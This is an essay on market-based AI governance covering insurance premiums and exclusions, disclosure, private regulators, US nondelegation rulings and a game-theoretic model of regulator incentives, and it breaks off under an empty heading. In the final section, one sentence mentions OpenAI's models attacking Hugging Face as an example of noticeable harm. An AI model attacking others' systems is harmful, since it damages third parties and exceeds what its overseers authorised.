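The case study for investors is BP. Its shares lost about half their value within roughly two months of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, which killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill. Poor safety can therefore be very expensive for shareholders. But an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had already killed fifteen people in 2005, and investor pressure after that warning was not enough to prevent the second disaster.

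AI investors have had warnings too. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and CSIS says Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn more attention to gaps in their insurance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But an investor can know about a serious danger and still think it worth the risk. Someone who invests $100 million in a developer can lose no more than that, even if its models cause $50 billion of damage, and might make many times their investment if the company succeeds.

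### A premium that pays for an audit

An insurance premium has to cover the expected loss plus a loading, which pays for the insurer's expenses, profit and margin for error. If *p* is the yearly chance of a loss, *L* its size and *k* the loading as a share of the expected loss, then

premium = *p* × *L* × (1 + *k*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retailer lets an AI agent approve refunds. Its insurer estimates a 2% yearly chance that the agent will cause a $10 million loss, and adds a 50% loading. An auditor then finds that the retailer caps the agent's spending and has a person check large refunds, so the insurer lowers its estimate to 1%.

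| | Without an audit | With an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Loading | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Audit fee | None | $60,000 |
| Total yearly cost | $300,000 | $210,000 |

The discount pays for the audit and leaves the retailer $90,000 better off. A retailer without these safeguards could spend up to $90,000 a year on them without losing money, so it would have a financial reason to become safer even if no law required it.

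Tomei and colleagues use the example of commercial property insurance, where this sort of bargain is familiar. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It writes model fire codes, and insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes, as CSIS explains. But the codes bind builders only where state and local governments adopt them. Insurers also have many years of records on which buildings burn.

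The calculation also assumes that the retailer would have to pay for the loss. Suppose the victims are customers, and the law is so unclear that they recover only a fifth of what they lose. The expected payout is then $40,000, and the premium is $60,000. An audit that halves the risk saves $30,000, which is only half its fee, so the retailer doesn't buy one and the agent remains as dangerous as before. Ball's safe harbour would have a similar effect on insurance against misuse, because a developer has less reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring.

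### Rare, shared and very large losses

An insurance discount has to reflect a real difference in risk, which is hard to detect when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a careful one has half that chance. If an insurer watched ten careless developers for twenty years, it would have about an 82% chance of seeing no disaster. For ten careful developers, the chance would be about 90%. Past claims would hardly help the insurer tell the groups apart, so it would have to rely on tests and expert judgement.

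Losses that hit many customers at once are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells the audited retailer's policy to 1,000 companies, collecting $150 million a year in premiums and expecting to pay $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, it will almost never face more than twenty claims in a year, or $200 million. But if all the companies use the same model, a single flaw could hit all of them. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but a year when it happens costs the insurer $10 billion, or about 67 years of premiums.

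A smaller version of the problem can arise within one company. National Law Review's *Client Alert* points out that a chatbot may give a bad answer to thousands of customers, whereas a bad email from an employee reaches only one. Across the industry, a few models serve very many businesses. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once.

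Some possible losses are also far larger than any available policy. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Suppose a developer with that much cover could cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But the policy pays only the first 3% of the loss, so the insurer's expected payout falls by $150,000 a year. The developer still has a reason to care about the uninsured part, but only up to the value of everything it owns, because victims or taxpayers pay the rest.

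Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban, so governments would probably have to share the risk. American nuclear operators have had a federal guarantee since 1957. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from insurers, brokers and researchers, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a similar arrangement for AI. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would back both.

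This could make insurance available, but it could also weaken the incentive Tomei and colleagues want. If taxpayers cover the worst losses for free, investors can ignore them. The industry fund reduces this danger because developers would pay for one another's disasters. But careful developers would pay for careless ones unless the fund charged riskier companies more. To do that, the fund would again face the difficulty of telling which companies are riskier.

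### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance predates generative AI and doesn't mention it. Insurers call this silent coverage, because a policy that covers injuries in general may also cover those an AI system causes. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. Tomei and colleagues' mechanism can't work properly under silent coverage, since an insurer that hasn't considered AI can't charge careless users of it more.

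Insurers have started to consider AI risk, and many have prepared to exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this could deny cover to a company wrongly accused of using AI, but courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, according to the article.

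More than 60 American insurers had filed to use AI exclusions by August 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and says it is "regulating by withdrawal". This probably overstates how much insurers have withdrawn. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says traditional policies still cover many AI losses, including accidents with self-driving cars, and the insurer AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion it had filed. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has threatened to move clients away from insurers that exclude AI.

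A general exclusion is still a problem for Tomei and colleagues, because it treats careful and careless companies alike. A retailer that caps its AI agent's spending loses cover along with one that doesn't, so neither can earn a discount. Some companies might avoid AI as a result. Others would use it without cover and might have no money to pay their victims' claims.

Specialist insurers come closer to the paper's idea. Munich Re's policy pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that Armilla tests models before covering them and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, requires customers to be certified under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Its customers include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs,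 and outside testers check compliance every quarter. Hindustan Times describes such testing before cover as "a de facto audit".

AIUC both certifies and insures, which is useful because the insurers behind its policies will pay more claims if its standard is too weak. But AIUC and Munich Re cover at most $50 million per customer, and Armilla's limit is $25 million. That may be enough for a retailer whose AI refund agent malfunctions, but specialist insurers say the largest AI companies face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Although these insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was thirty times AIUC's limit.

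The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a dedicated market would develop as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and it shows that a market can grow without making its customers much safer. As CSIS reports, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By covering ransoms, insurers may even have helped finance more attacks. Critics of regulatory markets fear the same race to the bottom, which happened in cyber insurance even though the insurers had their own money at stake.

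### What disclosure can fix

Tomei and colleagues consider standardised disclosure the foundation for all four mechanisms. Companies would publish comparable information about how they develop and deploy AI systems. Similarly, investors can compare two companies' profits because accountants follow common rules. Without common rules for AI disclosure, two developers could each report that their models refuse 95% of harmful requests, even if one tested its model on much easier requests. An insurer would have to run its own tests to compare them.

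Insurers badly need information about AI risks. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that generative AI failed three of nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, including the one on information asymmetry. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers collected little data on how customers used AI, and that most answers about the risks rested on opinion. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate restricted frontier models that they had no access to, especially once the strongest models had reached the top of the public tests.

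A shared record of accidents would help as well. American pilots report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar system for AI, with compulsory reports for severe incidents in fields such as healthcare. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised incident data, although they doubt that insurers regulate well. A company that voluntarily reported an embarrassing failure would bear all the harm from disclosing it but share the benefit with its competitors, so a government may have to require reports or protect those who make them.

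Disclosure addresses the information asymmetry but does little about the externality. Suppose a developer publishes a thorough, honest report showing that its model makes fraud easier. Its customers aren't the people losing money, and if the victims can't sue, neither its insurer nor its investors have to pay. Customers, insurer and investors can all read the report and carry on as before. Publicity might still embarrass the company or persuade a legislature to act, but the pressure would then come from reputation and politics rather than from prices, which were supposed to provide it.

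### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, accept that government needs private companies' technical knowledge, but argue that only government can close the democratic deficit, because markets can't supply public accountability. They also argue that only government should set minimum requirements for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and license the organisations that oversee AI companies. Universal requirements would protect a careful developer from competitors that save money by taking more risk.

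They support this with historical examples. In the nineteenth century, American railways agreed among themselves on time zones, track widths and signals. These were mainly coordination problems, where everyone gained from agreement. FINRA, which regulates brokers, answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield and Freedman also describe ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, as working under delegation from the US government, but the government gave up its oversight role in 2016. ICANN has continued without that oversight, but its work is mostly technical coordination, so it doesn't show that a private body can settle disputes about values.

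Tomei and colleagues claim that insurers can't price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only government can provide. This is largely right for harm to strangers, as the retailer's audit showed, but it goes too far as a general rule. Munich Re can pay a customer whose model performs badly without anyone deciding who was legally at fault, and other insurers have sold policies while the law was unsettled. Clearer rules would probably still lead to larger policies and better prices.

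Tomei and colleagues can answer much of the rest by pointing out that they never proposed markets as a substitute for government. An insurer or a hospital can demand better testing this year, while a legislature is still debating what to require. Hadfield and Freedman rely on the same pressures. They want government to license private verifiers, and expect lower premiums and purchasing rules to encourage developers to use them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model and paid for the CSIS report that recommends it, so the report's agreement with Hadfield and Freedman is weaker evidence for licensing than it might seem.

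The harder problem for Tomei and colleagues is harm that no one has to pay compensation for. Hadfield and Freedman list disinformation as a risk for which a government could set a required outcome. If AI-generated falsehoods make millions of voters trust elections slightly less, no single voter has a loss worth suing over, and perhaps none has a legal claim at all. An insurer would have nothing to pay and so no reason to charge more. Neither better disclosure nor a larger insurance market would change this. A legislature could put a price on the harm through a fine or tax, but it would first have to decide how much the harm matters.

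## The case for keeping regulation in public hands

A legislature that sets an acceptable accident rate, or puts a price on disinformation, makes a political choice. Supporters of public regulation argue that whoever turns such a goal into detailed requirements makes many more political choices. They also argue that some AI risks require powers only a state has, and that a government able to supervise private regulators could regulate the companies itself. The US Constitution also limits how much power the federal government can give a private body.

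Leicht makes the second and third of these arguments but still accepts private governance in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, on the condition that governments build up their own expertise at the same time.

### Who decides what counts as acceptable

One of the required outcomes that Hadfield and Clark suggest is a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents in self-driving vehicles. Suppose a law says this about taxis, and two driving systems would cause these deaths in a year:

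| | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| System B | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose that, of two driverless taxi systems, System B causes fewer deaths overall but System A kills fewer pedestrians. One private regulator counts every death equally and requires System B. A competitor gives more weight to pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in a driverless car, and requires System A. Both can defend their reading of the law, and more testing wouldn't show which is right. The taxi company then chooses between the regulators, and it has a commercial reason to care more about its passengers. The pedestrians have no contract with either regulator and can't vote either one out.

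A public agency would face the same choice, but American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Voters can also punish the politicians in charge. The agency's decision would apply to every taxi, whereas in a regulatory market a pedestrian's safety would depend on which regulator the owner of the passing taxi had hired.

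Defenders of private regulators can reply that agencies are not very democratic either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has upheld laws telling an official only to set "fair and equitable" prices, which leaves an unelected official to decide what is fair. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for comparing private governance with government as it actually works. It draws on economist Harold Demsetz's "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. The paper concedes that private rule-making can suffer from a democratic deficit and industry capture, but points out that democratic accountability often makes rules slower to change.

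However, Mueller and Yoo defend voluntary standards that committees write through open processes. Companies would have to obey a licensed private regulator, and the regulator has a reason to keep its methods secret because it competes on them. Mueller and Yoo's reply applies to regulatory markets only if a licence requires the regulator to publish its requirements and consult the people affected by them.

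The legislature could also settle the matter itself by setting a separate limit on pedestrian deaths. This works for taxis because anyone can count deaths without understanding the software. It works less well for lending, where choosing between equal error rates and equal approval rates is both a political and a technical decision. A government that could write that requirement would have overcome much of the technical deficit that led Hadfield and Clark to propose private regulators. The legitimacy objection is therefore strongest in cases like lending, where governments most need help with the details.

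### Access, secrets and the power to stop a release

Ball's certifiers influence developers mainly through the threat of later lawsuits. Leicht objects in The Dispatch that nobody in such a scheme can stop a reckless release, and victims can only sue afterwards. He compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose good ratings for risky loans came under serious scrutiny only after the 2008 financial crisis. He writes that on the gravest risks, "only the government is empowered to act".

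Suppose a private tester suspects that an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen, and the developer refuses to allow more tests. The tester can withdraw its certificate or end the contract, but a state with the right laws can fine the developer until it hands over the model, search its offices and forbid the release.

This objection applies less to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory system, because a developer can't leave it and keep operating as before. A law could also forbid the release of any model that a private regulator had not approved. But if a developer released the model anyway, public prosecutors and courts would have to enforce the law.

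Secrecy is another difficulty. Testing whether a model gives away weapons knowledge may require classified information. Leicht expects developers to exploit this, because a company can much more easily claim that a private firm can't be trusted with sensitive information than that its own government is a security risk. He worries that officials might presume that favoured developers comply, while everyone else bears the cost of private regulation. If the government instead imposed security standards on the private regulators, it could use those standards to choose which ones survived.

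Private companies could still run the tests under public regulation. Private defence contractors already handle state secrets under security clearances, and a government can act on a private tester's findings. Leicht himself would accept a system in which private bodies regulate AI as a consumer technology while the government keeps "a strong and narrow mandate" for the most dangerous systems. But he objects that nobody can say in advance which systems those will be. Officials would have to keep examining ordinary commercial models to find the ones that need government intervention, duplicating the private regulators' work.

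A state may also want a powerful model for itself. The US Department of War pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, and a public regulator under the same president might have found it hard to defend those limits. An independent private regulator would have no military to supply, but it would need a licence from the same government. The argument from power is convincing on why the state must be able to stop a dangerous release, but less convincing on why the state should judge whether a release is dangerous.

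### Two sets of experts

If officials must understand AI well enough to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, they may as well regulate the AI companies directly. Hadfield and Clark answer that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, but this advantage depends on how many companies there are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government spends $50 million a year on the expertise to judge AI safety in some field, whether it supervises companies or private regulators. Supervision costs another $1 million for each company, or $3 million for each private regulator, whose work is more complicated to check. Each private regulator spends $20 million on its own experts and $1 million on each client.

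| Yearly cost | 1,000 companies, 8 private regulators | 5 companies, 2 private regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulates companies directly | $1,050 million | $55 million |
| Government supervises private regulators | $74 million | $56 million |
| Private regulators' own costs | $1,160 million | $45 million |
| Total with private regulators | $1,234 million | $101 million |

With a thousand companies, the government saves $976 million, although the companies pay more than that in fees. (A public agency could charge fees too, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for reviewing new drugs.) With five companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, the government saves nothing and the total cost nearly doubles.

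This result assumes that supervising regulators takes as much expertise as supervising companies. It may take less, because officials could compare the results of rival red teams. But even if the government needed only half the expertise, the total for five companies would be $76 million, still well above the cost of direct regulation. Private regulators would probably not be cheaper at the frontier, so they would have to regulate better to be justified.

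Leicht adds that splitting responsibility for everyday and catastrophic risks removes a political benefit. When a single agency handles both, public pressure to deal with everyday risks also brings in funding for staff who could recognise a catastrophe.

The one real advantage of duplication is that a second inspector may catch what the first one missed. If a public agency and a private regulator each overlook 20% of dangerous flaws, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of flaws escape both. If they run the same published tests and hire from the same few companies, close to 20% could escape both. So a government that pays for two sets of experts should want them to work differently, and it needs enough expertise of its own to disagree with the private regulator.

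### The constitutional limit in the United States

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the federal government's ability to hand its powers to private parties. The Congressional Research Service explains that a private body may help a federal agency only if the agency has authority over it and supervises its work. The rule comes from the separation of powers. Some private delegations also violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law.

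In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave private businesses power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised system in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

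The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more widely available. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set the payment rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court replied that it was enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

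Whether a private body can enforce rules as well as propose them is a harder question. Courts are now divided over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could only check that the rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to the rules on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules.

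The same court ruled in June 2026 that the change had fixed the problem with rule-making but not the one with enforcement. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a penalty later, but the penalty normally took effect at once. One woman, fined $55,000 and barred from racing for four years, settled while her appeal was pending. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, where the enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

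The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio among other states, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It considered later review sufficient, and noted that the FTC could use its rule-making power to require the Authority to ask permission before enforcing anything. At the hearing, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton said, "It happens all the time that governments rely on private entities to do things," according to TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*. The two courts therefore disagree mainly about whether an agency must actually use its control.

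Parties from both cases petitioned the Supreme Court, and the federal government asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026. The horse-racing law remained in effect after the June ruling, although an injunction blocked its enforcement in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

FINRA, the private regulator of securities brokers, has faced a similar challenge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can rewrite FINRA's rules, and Congress copied that provision when it repaired the horse-racing law. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the firm would probably win its argument that immediate expulsion gave a private body too much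 power. The ruling was preliminary and did not threaten FINRA's existence.

### Which parts of the AI proposals are vulnerable

Congress has enacted neither Hadfield and Clark's proposal nor Ball's, so these cases only suggest how courts might treat them.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would not have to approve each requirement that a private regulator imposes on companies. This is probably the feature most vulnerable to legal challenge, since in both *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* a private proposal needed an agency's approval before it took effect. A company's agreement to the requirements in a contract would be a weak defense, because the law would force the company to sign a contract with some regulator.

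A private regulator's power to fine clients is vulnerable to legal challenge in the Fifth Circuit and safer in the Sixth. The power to withdraw a company's permission to operate, which Clark and Hadfield included in their 2019 proposal, looks much like FINRA's power to expel a broker. Both powers would be safer if the licensing authority had to confirm penalties before they took effect.

*Carter* threatens either proposal less if the private regulators are independent of the industry. The Fifth Circuit rejected the due process claim against the horse-racing law because the law did not put people with a financial interest in charge of their competitors. Ball's rules about certifiers' staff selling their shares could therefore help in court as well as in practice. The pilot that Clark and Hadfield described in 2019, which could let an industry consortium authorise its own members' units as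 regulators, would be much harder to defend.

Ball's certifiers have less power over developers, who join voluntarily and can leave. But their certificates would take away the right to sue from people who never agreed to the scheme. Congress could answer that it created the safe harbour itself and that the certificate only determines who qualifies, much as California's refrigerant rule relies on a private engineering specification. But lawmakers can read an existing specification before they adopt it, which they can't do with requirements a certifier writes later.

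Ball also gives his commission no general power to make rules, because he wants to prevent political interference. But this leaves the commission in a position similar to the FTC's before Congress amended the horse-racing law. A commission that could change certifiers' standards would be safer in court but more open to political interference. The rebuttable presumption would also help in court, because a judge or jury would still have the final say on whether the developer had been careful.

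The federal separation of powers would not prevent a state from adopting either proposal. The state would still have to comply with its own constitution, which may also limit delegation to private parties, and with the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

At the federal level, the legally safest design would give a public body final authority over standards and penalties. This would slow the private regulators down and might not satisfy the critics. The Supreme Court accepts an agency's approval however readily the agency gives it, so a licensing authority could meet the constitutional test for standards by approving every one that private regulators sent it, even if nobody on its staff could recognise a bad one.

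## A game-theoretic model of strict and lenient regulators

Even if a licensing authority can't recognise a bad private regulator, it might be able to pay regulators in a way that makes leniency unprofitable. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model to study which payments would do this. They extend Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market by having the government pay each private regulator for each company it oversees. They compare two ways of making this payment and find that the one that looks more efficient fails.

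### Copying whatever pays

In an evolutionary game, players copy others who are earning more instead of working out the best strategy in advance, so profitable strategies replace unprofitable ones. The model has two populations, 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, and players copy only members of their own population.

If a player compares itself with a peer that earns *x* more, the probability that it copies the peer is

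1 / (1 + e<sup>−β*x*</sup>),

where β measures how strongly earnings influence copying. With the paper's β of 0.02, a company has a 50% chance of copying a peer that earns the same and a 90% chance of copying one that earns 110 more. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the two populations spend on each combination of strategies in the long run.

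A private regulator can be strict or lenient (the paper's terms are "high-quality" and "low-quality"). A strict regulator pays for the staff and tools it needs to evaluate advanced AI, and a lenient one doesn't. Companies see which kind they face before they act, and have three strategies:

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditional, which means safe under a strict regulator and unsafe under a lenient one.

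### Why companies cut corners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the companies' side of the model. Two companies race for a prize *B*, such as being first to market with a powerful system. Safe development takes time *W* and costs *c* per unit of time. A company that skips safety works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

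In the baseline example, *B*/*W* is 100, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *p*<sub>r</sub> is 60%. Two safe companies each have an even chance of the prize, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49 per unit of time. If only one skips safety, it wins sooner, which makes the prize worth 150 per unit of time, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it expects 60. If both skip safety, each expects 30.

A strict regulator catches an unsafe company with probability *p*<sub>h</sub>, here 60%, and slows it to a fraction φ of the safe speed, here a half. The slowed company still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

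| Regulator | Rival | A safe company earns | An unsafe company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Safe | 49 | 60 |
| Lenient | Unsafe | −1 | 30 |
| Strict | Safe | 49 | 44 |
| Strict | Unsafe | 39 | 25 |

(The paper's own payoff matrix leaves out the factor *s* where an undetected unsafe company beats a safe one. The table restores it, in line with Han and colleagues' race.)

Under a lenient regulator, a company earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if neither was. Under a strict regulator, a company earns more by being safe, again whatever its rival does. With these numbers, a regulator has to catch roughly 40% of unsafe companies for safe behaviour to prevail.

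Han and colleagues call the situation without effective regulation a dilemma zone. When the prize is large and close, it covers risks in the range

1 − 1/*s* < *p*<sub>r</sub> < 1 − 1/(3*s*),

which for *s* = 1.5 means a risk of disaster between 33% and 78%. Above this range, the danger is enough to make companies careful. Below it, companies as a group earn more by taking the risk, and the model counts any regulation that slows them down as overregulation.

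### What the regulators earn

Bova and colleagues assume that strict regulators lose money. A strict regulator's net profit per client, *r*<sub>h</sub>, is −1, while a lenient regulator's, *r*<sub>l</sub>, is 0. Without government money, every regulator would therefore learn to be lenient. A flat payment to all regulators would not change this, because lenient ones would still earn 1 more per client.

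Under what Bova and colleagues call a Bounty Incentive, the government instead pays an amount *g* only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under their Vigilant Incentives, it pays *g* to every regulator and takes the money back from any that failed to detect unsafe conduct. The table gives each regulator's earnings as a formula and as a number, with *g* = 1.2, *p*<sub>h</sub> = 0.6 and a lenient regulator's detection rate, *p*<sub>l</sub>, of 0.

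| Companies are | Bounty, strict regulator | Bounty, lenient regulator | Vigilant, strict regulator | Vigilant, lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *r*<sub>h</sub> = −1 | *r*<sub>l</sub> = 0 | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* = 0.2 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *gp*<sub>h</sub> = −0.28 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub> = 0 | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *gp*<sub>h</sub><sup>2</sup> = −0.57 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0 |
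| Conditional | *r*<sub>h</sub> = −1 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub> = 0 | *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* = 0.2 | *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0 |

Under Vigilant Incentives, a strict regulator whose clients are always unsafe loses 1 by being strict. It keeps the payment of 1.2 only if it misses no unsafe company. Since two companies are racing, it presumably has to catch both, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its expected earnings are therefore −1 + 1.2 × 0.36, or about −0.57.

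### Why the bounty fails

Under the bounty, a strict regulator earns less than a lenient one in every row of the table. The bounty is 1.2 and a regulator collects it 60% of the time, so it brings in an average of 0.72, which doesn't cover the cost of strictness even when every company is unsafe.

Suppose the government raises the bounty to 2.5. A strict regulator with unsafe clients now earns −1 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so other regulators copy it. But companies can see that their regulators have become strict, and they learn to behave safely. Strict regulators then have nobody to catch and collect no bounties, so they earn −1 and become lenient again, and the companies become unsafe again.

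Bova and colleagues conclude that spending more on bounties would not reduce the risk. This is right about where regulators end up if they think ahead, because a regulator that expects strictness to make its clients safe also expects no bounties. The conclusion may be too strong for regulators that only copy one another, since a large bounty could make them strict temporarily. A bounty above 1/*p*<sub>h</sub>, or about 1.7 here, can support strict regulators permanently only if companies stay unsafe however strict the regulator is, in which case regulators catch unsafe companies but don't deter them.

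Economists had found something similar in models of policing. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied a game in which the inspector moves first, as the regulator does here, and showed that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. But *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds that a balance of rewards for successful enforcement and penalties for weak enforcement minimises theft, whereas Becker and Stigler had argued in 1974 that rewards were preferable.

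The policing model includes wrongful arrests, but the regulators in Bova and colleagues' model never accuse a safe company. Bova and colleagues do warn, separately from the model, that regulators paid for each violation they catch might fake or exaggerate violations. Adding false accusations to their model would probably make the bounty look even worse, but it would also let strict regulators harm safe companies.

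### Why Vigilant Incentives do better

With Vigilant Incentives, the last row of the table matters most. If companies are conditional, a strict regulator makes them safe, keeps the payment and earns 0.2. A lenient regulator loses the payment and earns 0 because it fails to catch its clients misbehaving. Strictness therefore spreads, and it remains profitable after companies have become safe.

In general, strictness is the better choice when companies are conditional if

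*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>).

If lenient regulators catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of strictness, which is 1 in the baseline. If they catch half of them, the payment has to exceed 1.33, and strictness also achieves less.

Even then, not every regulator stays strict, because strict regulators depend on there being companies that would act unsafely under lenient ones. While all regulators are strict, conditional companies and always-safe companies behave the same and earn the same, so companies can drift towards being always safe. The first row then applies, and a lenient regulator earns 1.2 against a strict one's 0.2, because the government pays for vigilance that no company is testing. Regulators become lenient, and companies discover that they can cut corners. Recovery is slow, because strictness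 gives regulators no advantage while companies are always unsafe, and it begins only when some companies drift back to the conditional strategy.

A larger payment makes these lapses rarer. Under the table's formulas, regulators earn more by being strict, even when companies are always unsafe, once *g* exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The peer-reviewed version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), reports this change at *g* = 2, which the printed formulas don't support. Payments this large also keep regulators strict where regulation is harmful in the model, so Bova and colleagues recommend a payment only slightly above the minimum unless AI could do serious harm to outsiders.

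The journal version, which calls the regulators auditors, also tests putting only part of the money into bounties. If a fifth goes to bounties, strict auditing collapses, because the remaining four-fifths of the 1.2 budget is 0.96, less than the cost of strictness. A tenth does little damage, because the remaining 1.08 still exceeds that cost. With a larger budget, a fifth in bounties should do much less harm.

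### What the government has to find out

The government can take back a payment only if it discovers unsafe conduct that a private regulator missed. In the table, the government eventually discovers every such case, even though a strict regulator with expensive tools catches only 60% of unsafe companies.

Suppose instead that it discovers a missed case only with probability *q*. A lenient regulator with conditional clients then keeps the payment with probability 1 − *q*, and strictness is the better choice only if

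*g* > 1/*q*,

again with a cost of strictness of 1 and lenient regulators that catch nobody. If the government discovers half of the missed cases, the payment has to be more than twice the cost of strictness. If it discovers one in a hundred, the payment has to be more than a hundred times the cost, for every regulator and every client.

This assumption works for harms that someone will notice. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the victim could notice, and a government could have asked which regulator had approved the tests. The assumption fits bioweapon risk poorly, because there may be no attacks to count. The government would have to test models itself, and so pay for a second set of experts. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs this expertise, and describe regulatory markets and government monitoring as complements.

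Fining regulators would save public money, and in the journal version, a high enough penalty eliminates lenient auditing at all but the lowest risks. But a strict auditor that misses four in ten unsafe companies could also be fined. If it can't show that it did everything reasonable, it might leave the market.

### The comparison with a public agency

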